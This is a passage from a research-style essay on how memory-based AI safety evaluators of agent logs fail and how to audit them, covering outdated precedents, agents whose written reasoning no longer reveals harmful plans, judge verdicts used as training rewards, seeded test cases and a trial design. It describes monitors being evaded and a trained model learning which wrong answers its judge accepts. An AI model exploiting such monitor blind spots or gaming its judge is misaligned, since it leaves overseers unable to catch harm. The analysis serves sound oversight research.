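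Old cases can mislead an evaluator when they still look like new ones. Suppose a weak agent deletes a folder after guessing what is in it, and a reviewer correctly marks the log unsafe. Later, a stronger agent reads every file, finds that they are all duplicates and issues the same command. The text of the two logs is similar, so the earlier verdict could lead the evaluator to wrongly mark the new log unsafe.

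Singh and colleagues did not test memories, and the closest evidence is indirect. AgentAuditor kept most of its gain when its stored cases came from a different benchmark, and Membrane missed far fewer attacks of a new kind once it could learn during use. Neither study compared older agents with newer ones. A developer could do so by building a memory from an old agent's logs and testing it on a new agent's logs.

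### Rules that have become outdated

The correct verdict can change even when the cases look the same as before. Suppose a company lets its agents delete test databases, and the evaluator stores 27 logs of these deletions as safe. The company then starts keeping the only copy of some results in these databases and forbids agents from deleting the databases. Reviewers mark the next three deletions unsafe.

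All 30 labels were correct when the reviewers gave them. But if the 30 logs are equally similar to a new deletion and the program retrieves three of them at random, the chance that at least two follow the new rule is only 2%. The company would need 27 labels under the new rule to match the number under the old one. It would do better to remove the old labels, which is easy if the program has recorded each label's date and the rule behind it.

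A memory of general rules needs only one change, but the program has to detect that the change is due, and safeguards against wrong labels can delay detection. LiSA, the guard that Kim and colleagues tested, scores each rule by a cautious estimate of its reliability. When the score is the 10th percentile, a rule with five successes falls below 0.5 after two failures, while a rule with 20 successes falls below it after 13. A long record of successes keeps a good rule's score high despite a few wrong labels, but it also keeps the score high after the rule has become wrong. The program could count only recent results, but then a few wrong labels would do more damage.

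In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents revise stored rules when the world changes. Their agents traded in simulated markets based partly on real cryptocurrency data. Each agent could change its stored memories or written instructions, but not its underlying model. It traded through three episodes in which the market followed one pattern, then two in which the market followed another. The researchers measured how much the agent's score under the new pattern rose after each of those last two episodes, and subtracted the change for an agent that stored nothing.

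The table shows five of the nine methods they compared with that agent. Single-evidence memory writes a rule after every episode. Consolidated memory uses a rule only after several episodes support it. Reflection stores a summary of each episode. The last two methods rewrite a document of instructions. The first two columns of figures come from separate runs in which the pattern never changed. They show how far the agent's score on new tasks exceeded that of the agent that stored nothing.

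| Method | Similar new tasks | Less similar new tasks | Revision after one episode | Revision after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-evidence memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | +0.47 | +0.72 |
| Consolidated memory | −0.04 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Reflection | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.24 | −0.33 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +0.67 | +0.28 |

Single-evidence memory had the highest score for revision after two episodes but did worse than no memory when the pattern stayed the same. Consolidated memory, which waits for more evidence, revised less. One would expect this trade-off between learning quickly and resisting noise. However, no method's revision score was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking could be due to chance.

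The agents might have adapted with more time, since two episodes are very little evidence of a change and trading results are noisy. But they received feedback after every episode, which few evaluators do. The experiment gives developers no reason to expect an evaluator to discard its own outdated rules.

If an evaluator tests a revised rule on past cases before accepting it, most of those cases will count against a correct revision after a reversal, because they follow the old rule. Lin and colleagues found that checks on proposed updates cut the share of cases in which the agent accepted a harmful one from 12.4% to 6.2%. But the agent also passed over a better update 16.5% of the time, which had never happened without the checks. The checks did not appear to slow revision in this experiment, but they could for an evaluator with years of precedents.

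### When a cue stops predicting

A cue can lose validity even if no rule changes. Many evaluators read both an agent's commands and the reasoning it writes before acting. If an agent writes that the user asked for local branches only and then plans to delete shared ones, that text is a strong cue. Written reasoning is less useful as a cue if the agent can work out what to do without writing its reasoning down.

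This is becoming more common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model tested earlier could do this only for problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

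The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in model architecture. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The study also calls its measures imperfect proxies. Skill at doing mathematics without writing out the steps doesn't show how often an agent would leave a harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

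To see how this could affect a memory, suppose that 50 of 1,000 logs are harmful, and that the written reasoning looks suspicious in 30 of the harmful logs and 10 of the harmless ones. Newer agents then write less, and their reasoning looks suspicious in only 10 of the harmful logs.

| | Older agents | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of logs with suspicious reasoning | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
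| Harmful share of logs with clean reasoning | 20 of 960 (2.1%) | 40 of 980 (4.1%) |
| Harmful share of all logs | 5% | 5% |

Clean reasoning in a log used to lower the risk by more than half, but now it hardly makes a difference. An evaluator with precedents from the older agents would still treat it as evidence of safety. Those precedents are all labeled correctly, and the harmful ones are still useful because a written plan to do harm remains a bad sign. But the harmless ones are misleading because they suggest that a log with clean reasoning is probably safe.

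Fresh labels can correct this mistake, but they can't restore the lost information. Suppose an evaluator combines two unrelated cues, the agent's reasoning and its actions, which have correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 with the truth. The best weighted sum has a correlation of √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64. If the reasoning's correlation falls to 0.2, the old weights give 0.41 and the best new ones 0.45. Learning the new weights recovers only a small part of the loss. To recover the rest, the evaluator would need other cues, such as more detailed records of what the agent did.

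Falling cue validity differs from the problem Singh and colleagues studied. Their judges improved with newer training data because the information was still in the answers. When retraining or new precedents don't help, developers should consider whether the log still contains enough evidence.

### When verdicts train other models

An evaluator can also change its own future cases. Developers often use a judge's verdicts as rewards when they train a model, so the model learns to do what the judge accepts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what models learn from a judge this way. In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point.

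A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it rated the answer more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the test questions about former states whose capitals it could name before, even though none of these questions had appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. It had also retained most of the former-state capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know",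 Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

Strictness alone caused part of this. Llama refused 50% of the former-state capitals when it trained with the correct answers plus enough random rejections to make it say "I don't know" equally often. To isolate the rest of the effect, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 correct answers. Llama refused 31% of the capitals when the judge accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all 12.

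Mistakes about single answers spread much less than a consistent doubt about a kind of question, which became a general rule. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had learned which ones that judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

The usual measures would not have revealed the problem, because models trained by the judges refused about as many known answers overall as models trained with random rejections. Their refusals, however, were concentrated in certain categories. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges had the same doubt. They rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models they trained refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals those models had known before training.

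Once the trained model stops answering questions about former states, an evaluator that learns from experience also sees few correct answers of that kind, and people have little chance to notice that it rejects them. As with the doctor who spread typhoid, the evaluator's judgments have changed the evidence that could test them.

Memory could make the effect stronger. Precedents make verdicts on similar cases more alike, so a mistake that would have affected one log may be repeated consistently across logs of the same kind. If the evaluator judged every deletion of old branches dangerous in its first few precedents, a model trained on its verdicts might stop deleting branches even when the user asked it to. There would then be few such deletions to evaluate, and the evaluator would appear to have solved the problem.

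A judge can also make the cues it relies on less useful. In all eight runs, models trained with a judge that rewarded long answers gave long answers to new questions. If length had been a sign of quality before training, it would be of little use to the judge afterwards, because good and bad answers would both be long.

Yue and Vance did not test judges with memories, and their tasks had short factual answers. In one experiment on refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it could not show whether such blind spots spread in safety training.

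### Explaining new terms to a judge

Even if a memory is up to date, the evaluator may not use it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 judges decide whether user requests are safe. They call a judge context-sensitive if it changes its verdicts when given extra information about a case, and steerable if it changes them when the definition of "safe" changes.

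The first test used 194 requests written to include slang or references to events from after July 2024, around the time the judges' training data ended. A judge without this knowledge would often be unable to tell whether a request was safe. Adding a short explanation of the new terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations.

Explanations gave no consistent benefit on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About half of the requests required local knowledge, but most of the judges probably had it already. Judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of these requests, whatever explanation they received. They changed their verdicts about twice as often on the requests with new terms, and also more often when a request contained words rare in training data.

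Alloula and colleagues found that irrelevant explanations, taken from other requests, did little harm. This is encouraging for evaluators whose memory always retrieves a few cases, even when none is close. But an irrelevant explanation of a slang word is easy to ignore. A past log that looks similar but has a different correct verdict is more likely to mislead an evaluator, because agents are known to copy such precedents, a behavior called experience-following.

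### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

The judges responded much less to new definitions. Alloula and colleagues gave them a standard policy and then two altered versions. In one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. In the other, even neutral information on a sensitive subject was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

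With the standard policy, the judges had been about as accurate without a definition as with one. A company that tested its evaluator only on that policy could easily conclude that the evaluator was following its instructions, when it was actually applying what it had learned in training.

The judges did understand the new instructions. When Alloula and colleagues defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges sorted requests about sport perfectly. Some struggled when a definition conflicted with their training. The Claude models and one small model got 15% to 45% wrong when asked to apply the ball-sports rule to harmful requests, which they should then have marked as safe.

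In another version, the judges sorted requests into "class 1" and "class 2" under the same definitions, with no mention of safety. They made more than twice as many of the changes the new definitions called for as they had with the original wording, though still not all of them. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from what models associate with the words "safe" and "unsafe".

AgentAuditor's results are more hopeful. Its stored cases were labelled by either a Strict or a Lenient standard, and every model moved towards the standard used. Labelled cases with explanations may steer a judge better than a definition does. Or both standards may have been closer to what the models had learned in training than the definitions that Alloula and colleagues tried. Testing a definition and a set of labelled cases on the same logs would help to tell these explanations apart.

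### What a memory can correct

Alloula and colleagues describe a judge's response to new information as similar to Bayesian updating, in which a belief depends on the prior probability and the new evidence. Suppose three precedents should together multiply the odds that a log is harmful by 20. An evaluator that starts at 50% should then move to 95%, so the precedents determine its verdict. An evaluator that starts at 1% should move only to 17%, so it still passes the log.

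The evaluator is right to pass it if that 1% is well founded. But if the 1% comes from a blind spot, the precedents fail where the company needs them, because an evaluator's confident mistakes are the hardest to correct by memory.

A memory is therefore better at supplying missing facts than at correcting what the model learned in training. It can supply the function of a new tool, or the fact that a company treats investment figures as confidential, because training gave the model no contrary belief. It is less reliable for correcting a model that treats something forbidden as harmless or something allowed as dangerous. Storing a correction doesn't show that it has worked, so an engineer should rerun the evaluator on the log that prompted the correction and on several similar logs.

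When corrections fail, the company can choose a more steerable model. It can't identify one from accuracy scores, because Alloula and colleagues found no consistent relation between steerability and accuracy. Sensitivity to new information didn't reliably indicate steerability either. Nemotron, a safety-specific judge, changed its verdicts in response to context more than any other judge but did poorly with the ball-sports rule.

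Another way to avoid the problem is to have the model answer a checklist and use a fixed formula to turn its answers into a verdict. The formula applies the company's policy, so the model doesn't have to accept an unfamiliar meaning of "unsafe". The model's training could still influence its answers, but factual questions leave less room for this than an overall verdict does.

### When resistance is useful

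An evaluator should keep its own verdicts on the kinds of log where they are more accurate than the stored labels. But how readily a model changes its verdicts doesn't depend directly on how accurate they are. Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed their verdicts less when the words in a request were common in training data. Familiar words are a poor guide in a company where a common command has an unusual effect. For example, an evaluator could confidently classify deleting a folder called "temp" as harmless, and keep passing such deletions after several correct labels have shown that this company stores its only backups there.

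Resistance also protects an evaluator from people who want to mislead it. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is more vulnerable to incorrect information, and suggest that developers may have deliberately made some safety judges hard to redirect. This may partly explain why false feedback hardly increased Membrane's misses.

The right amount of resistance therefore depends partly on who can write to the memory. If only trusted engineers can add cases and they check each label, a company benefits from an evaluator that follows its precedents closely. If labels come from users or other models, a more resistant evaluator is safer, even though it will also ignore some valid corrections.

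## Supplying the missing feedback and testing for improvement

An evaluator that follows its precedents closely needs labels that people have checked, and the work often doesn't produce them. An organisation can supply the missing feedback in four ways, each of which fixes a different problem.

| Method | Defect it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of passed and flagged logs | Labels arrive for only some verdicts | Reviewers spend most of their time on harmless logs |
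| Seeded cases, which have known answers | Harmful logs are too rare to learn from or to measure misses | Someone has to write realistic cases and keep replacing them |
| Later correction of stored entries | Labels were wrong at first or have become outdated | The program has to keep records, and people have to judge old logs again |
| A second reviewer with different errors | The evaluator makes the same mistake every time | Each log needs a second judgment, and the reviewer raises false alarms of its own |

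### Random audits and the shortage of harmful logs

In a random audit, people review randomly chosen logs, so the evaluator's verdicts don't affect which logs get labeled, as they do with selective feedback. But finding harmful logs this way is slow because harm is rare. If 1 log in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 harmful logs, and reviewers would need more than 800 hours to find them at five minutes a log.

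Ten harmful logs are also too few to measure recall. If the evaluator caught eight of them, the 95% interval for its recall is roughly 44% to 97%. Finding no misses can be even less informative. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen passed logs and none is harmful, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 1 passed log in 1,000 is harmful. But an evaluator that passed every log could get the same result.

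The audit measures false alarms much better, because nearly all of the 10,000 logs are harmless. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 200 of the 9,990 harmless logs, its false alarm rate is 2.0%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%.

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling some logs more heavily than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 logs, the evaluator missed 10 harmful ones, eight among the 40 logs with suspicion scores of 50 to 69 and two among the 900 with lower scores. Suppose reviewers check all 40 logs in the first group and a random 90 in the second. They find all eight misses in the first group, and each miss they find in the second counts as ten because they checked one log in ten. On average this gives the correct total of 10, but about four times in five the reviewers will find nothing in the second group and estimate 8. They still have to check some low-scoring logs,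 because harmful logs in the evaluator's blind spot would have low scores.

### How people miss rare targets

Airport security has the same shortage of harmful cases. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons that hardly ever appear, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

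Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common. During normal screening, radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases together. The cancers were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

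*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger in experiments that gave accurate feedback after every answer, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that no target was there. The feedback finding comes from comparing different experiments. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

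An evaluator without a memory can't become more lenient from reviewing many harmless logs, because it never sees the earlier ones. If it had a memory and the program stored every log from a random audit there, about 999 in 1,000 precedents would be harmless, which could make the evaluator more lenient even if the labels were accurate and representative.

### Artificial threats in real luggage

Airports make threats more common in X-ray screening by adding artificial ones. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports also use the results to measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low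 must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

A company could do the same with an evaluator by adding harmful logs it has written or collected. If the evaluator catches 160 of 200 seeded logs, the 95% interval for its recall is about 74% to 85%. A random audit would need about 200,000 logs to include as many harmful ones. But the narrower interval applies only to logs like the seeded ones.

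Seeds can differ from real threats in ways that make them easier to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% looked wrong. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, some lay at an odd angle, and others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who learned to spot such signs would score well without getting better at finding weapons.

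Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. Hit rates on projected threats have also predicted how well screeners at a European airport detected real prohibited items in covert tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represent the items screeners need to detect, and enough results per person for a reliable score.

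Seeded logs may differ from real ones in ways that give them away. If a language model writes them, they may be shorter and tidier than real logs, or the user's request may always be clear. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell seeded logs from real harmful ones. If the classifier succeeds, the evaluator could learn to recognize seeded logs by the same differences.

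Seeding also needs ongoing administration. In May 2016, GAO, the US government's audit agency, reported that some airports had not sent their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the government's ability to use the results to improve training.

### Seeds that do not transfer

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on one kind of rare target helps people find another. In the main experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target and gave feedback.

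When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other one. When the extra trials included both letters, students improved more at finding a letter if it appeared in more of those trials. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students suggests why. The students looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen more often, but they did not search more thoroughly before answering that there was no target.

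A further experiment removed the feedback for some students. Averaged across both groups, the proportion of targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra trials. For the other letter, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit did not clearly depend on feedback, so most of it probably came from seeing the target more often.

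These targets were simple letters with almost no features in common. Seeds may transfer better between weapons, since extra trials with guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. But the extra trials also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, false alarms stayed below 2.2%, perhaps because the letters were easy to tell apart once seen.

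Choi and colleagues found similar evidence for Membrane, an AI guard. They filled its memory with examples of one attack method and tested it on others. On HarmBench, F1 averaged 80.8, compared with 92.8 when the stored examples and the test used the same method. On AgentHarm, the averages were 69.5 and 79.0. They describe this as keeping 87% to 88% of F1, but that doesn't measure how much of the memory's benefit transferred, because a guard with an empty memory would still score above zero. In a separate experiment, a full memory raised F1 by about 33 points on HarmBench and 11 on AgentHarm, while testing on different attack methods lowered it by 12.0 and 9.5 points. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the benefit transferred on HarmBench and perhaps little on AgentHarm.

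Poor transfer can make a precise estimate wrong. Suppose the evaluator's recall is 80% on the kinds of harm in its seed library, but only 40% on other kinds, which make up 30% of real harm. Its overall recall is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%, which is below the interval of 74% to 85%. Adding more seeds of the same kinds would narrow the interval without correcting it. A company can use the few harmful logs from its random audits to identify which kinds of seed are missing.

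Some methods that help people would not suit an evaluator. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and the participants then found more rare targets. Giving an evaluator this false feedback would fill its memory with wrong labels, and developers can often change its threshold directly instead. Seeds are more useful to an evaluator as labelled examples of rare harm and as a way to measure misses, though the same seed can't serve both purposes.

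### Correcting old entries and adding a second reviewer

Some outcomes become known only after the program has stored a verdict. An engineer may discover a month later that a deletion the evaluator passed destroyed somebody's work. If the program recorded the precedents used for each verdict, the engineer can correct the label and trace the later verdicts it affected. The company then has to pay someone to judge those logs again.

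Corrections that depend on complaints are another form of selective feedback, because people complain more readily about lost files than about needless caution, and they can't complain about a leak they never noticed. Reviewers should therefore also recheck a random sample of old entries. They can also recheck the entries the program retrieves most often, where a wrong label does the most damage. Xiong and colleagues used an unreliable language model to decide which records to delete and found that it was a poor substitute for reviewers.

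A second reviewer can find mistakes sooner if its errors are independent of the evaluator's. Suppose 50 logs are harmful and the evaluator catches 40. A reviewer that catches 80% of harmful logs, regardless of whether the evaluator caught them, will find about 8 of the 10 that the evaluator missed. A reviewer that misses the same kinds of logs as the evaluator may find none of them.

People can also use the two judges' catches to estimate the total number of harmful logs, after removing false alarms from both lists. If each judge catches 40 harmful logs and 32 of them are the same, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. If both catch the same 40, the estimate is 40, which suggests they missed none. They may still have missed some of the same logs, and only an audit of the logs both judges passed can reveal those.

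Some medical screening programmes use double screening, in which two people read every image. Becker and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether this helps people find rare targets, and that it may cost too much. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting seeded cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A second AI reviewer costs much less than a second radiologist, so a company could have a second AI reviewer read every log and send people the cases where the two verdicts differ, along with a random sample of the rest.

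### An automatic judge checked by hand

An organisation may want to use a strong language model in place of human auditors. *Remembering More, Risking More* compared one such model's labels with human labels. In the study, AI office assistants answered emails for a medical practice, a university registrar and an employee of the energy company Enron. The audit covered 855 emails, each answered once by an assistant with a memory of earlier emails and once by an assistant without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer was unsafe, for example because it leaked private information or made a promise the assistant had no authority to make.

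| What the judge assessed | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Correct passes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without memory | 79 | 35 | 4 | 737 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Answers with memory | 175 | 112 | 2 | 566 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Whether memory caused a violation | 81 | 80 | 0 | 694 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The study sorted 159 disagreements between the judge and the human labels by cause. In 78, the judge treated ordinary office work as a violation. In another 31, it cited information that wasn't in the answer, and in 26 it mistook a person's own data for somebody else's. For example, a student asked about his graduation status, the assistant told him, and the judge called this a breach of confidentiality.

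Suppose a program stored the judge's verdicts on the answers with memory as if they were true. Only 2 of its 568 "safe" labels would be wrong, but 112 of its 287 "unsafe" labels (39%) would be, including more than half of those on the registrar's emails. An evaluator using these labels as precedents would learn to flag a student's request for his own records, and would do so more consistently as similar cases accumulated.

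If harm were rarer, a much larger share of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong. People judged 21% of the answers with memory to be unsafe. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would raise about 165 false alarms for every violation it caught, so more than 99% of the "unsafe" precedents would be wrong. The judge might raise fewer false alarms on more routine emails, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce ten for every real violation.

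A judge like this can also distort the measured effect of a memory. Adding memory raised the share of answers the judge flagged as unsafe from 13% to 34%, while the share that humans labeled unsafe rose from 10% to 21%, about half as much. According to the study, the judge's errors don't depend on how much the memory contains, so they can't explain why violations increased as the memory grew. But the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe answers with memory and only 5% of those without, so it is hard to rule out that its errors explain part of that increase.

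Human reviewers would have found almost all of this judge's mistakes by checking only the cases it flagged. With a more lenient judge, they would need to check the cases it passed. A company can't know which kind of judge it has until people have reviewed a sample of both.

### A test that separates learning from other gains

*Remembering More, Risking More* also shows why a simple record of performance over time is misleading. An assistant with a memory worked through 1,867 emails that an Enron employee received as the company approached collapse. Its violations accumulated, but so did those of an assistant without a memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

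The researchers therefore froze a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 emails, without adding anything from the test to memory. Violations caused by memory still tended to rise as the memory grew. The researchers also repeated the test after shuffling the earlier emails individually or in blocks of 50. The rise mostly remained, although one tree-structured memory caused far fewer violations when the emails were shuffled individually.

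A company can adapt this design to find out whether an evaluator learns from its cases. It would run four copies with the same underlying model and the same instructions:

- The first has no memory and judges each log once.
- The second has no memory but makes as many model calls as the copies with memory, for example to reread the log and reconsider its verdict.
- The third has the memory as it stood at the start of the trial, which stays frozen.
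- The fourth starts with the same memory and keeps learning, under the test-then-learn rule.

The third copy should also make as many calls as the fourth, which may need extra ones to write lessons. The test logs should include seeded harmful cases for measuring misses and randomly chosen real logs for measuring false alarms. Some kinds of harm should appear only in the test, so that neither the starting memory nor the lessons from the trial include them. The results might look like this:

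| Copy | Misses, familiar kinds | Misses, unseen kinds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, one call | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| No memory, equal calls | 17% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Frozen memory, equal calls | 14% | 16% | 2.1% |
| Learning memory, equal calls | 8% | 16% | 2.6% |

In this hypothetical case, misses on familiar kinds of harm fall by 12 percentage points between the first copy and the last. Extra computation accounts for three of these points, the starting memory for three, and learning during the trial for six. The learning doesn't reduce misses on unseen kinds of harm, and it adds false alarms. If 1 log in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 logs the learning would prevent at most six misses and add about 500 false alarms.

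The company should repeat the trial with the learning cases in several random orders and once in their original order. Shuffling mixes old and new cases, so it can hide the harm that outdated precedents do when agents or rules change.

The test labels must not come from the same judge that fills the memory. An evaluator that copied Claude's verdicts on the 855 answers with memory would score 100% if Claude graded it, but 87% against the human labels. People should label the real test logs without seeing any copy's verdict.

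All four copies should judge the same test logs so the company can detect smaller improvements. Suppose the frozen copy catches 160 of 200 seeded cases and the learning copy catches 172. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, at about 74% to 85% and 80% to 90%. But if the learning copy caught 16 cases that the frozen one missed, and missed four that the frozen one caught, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.
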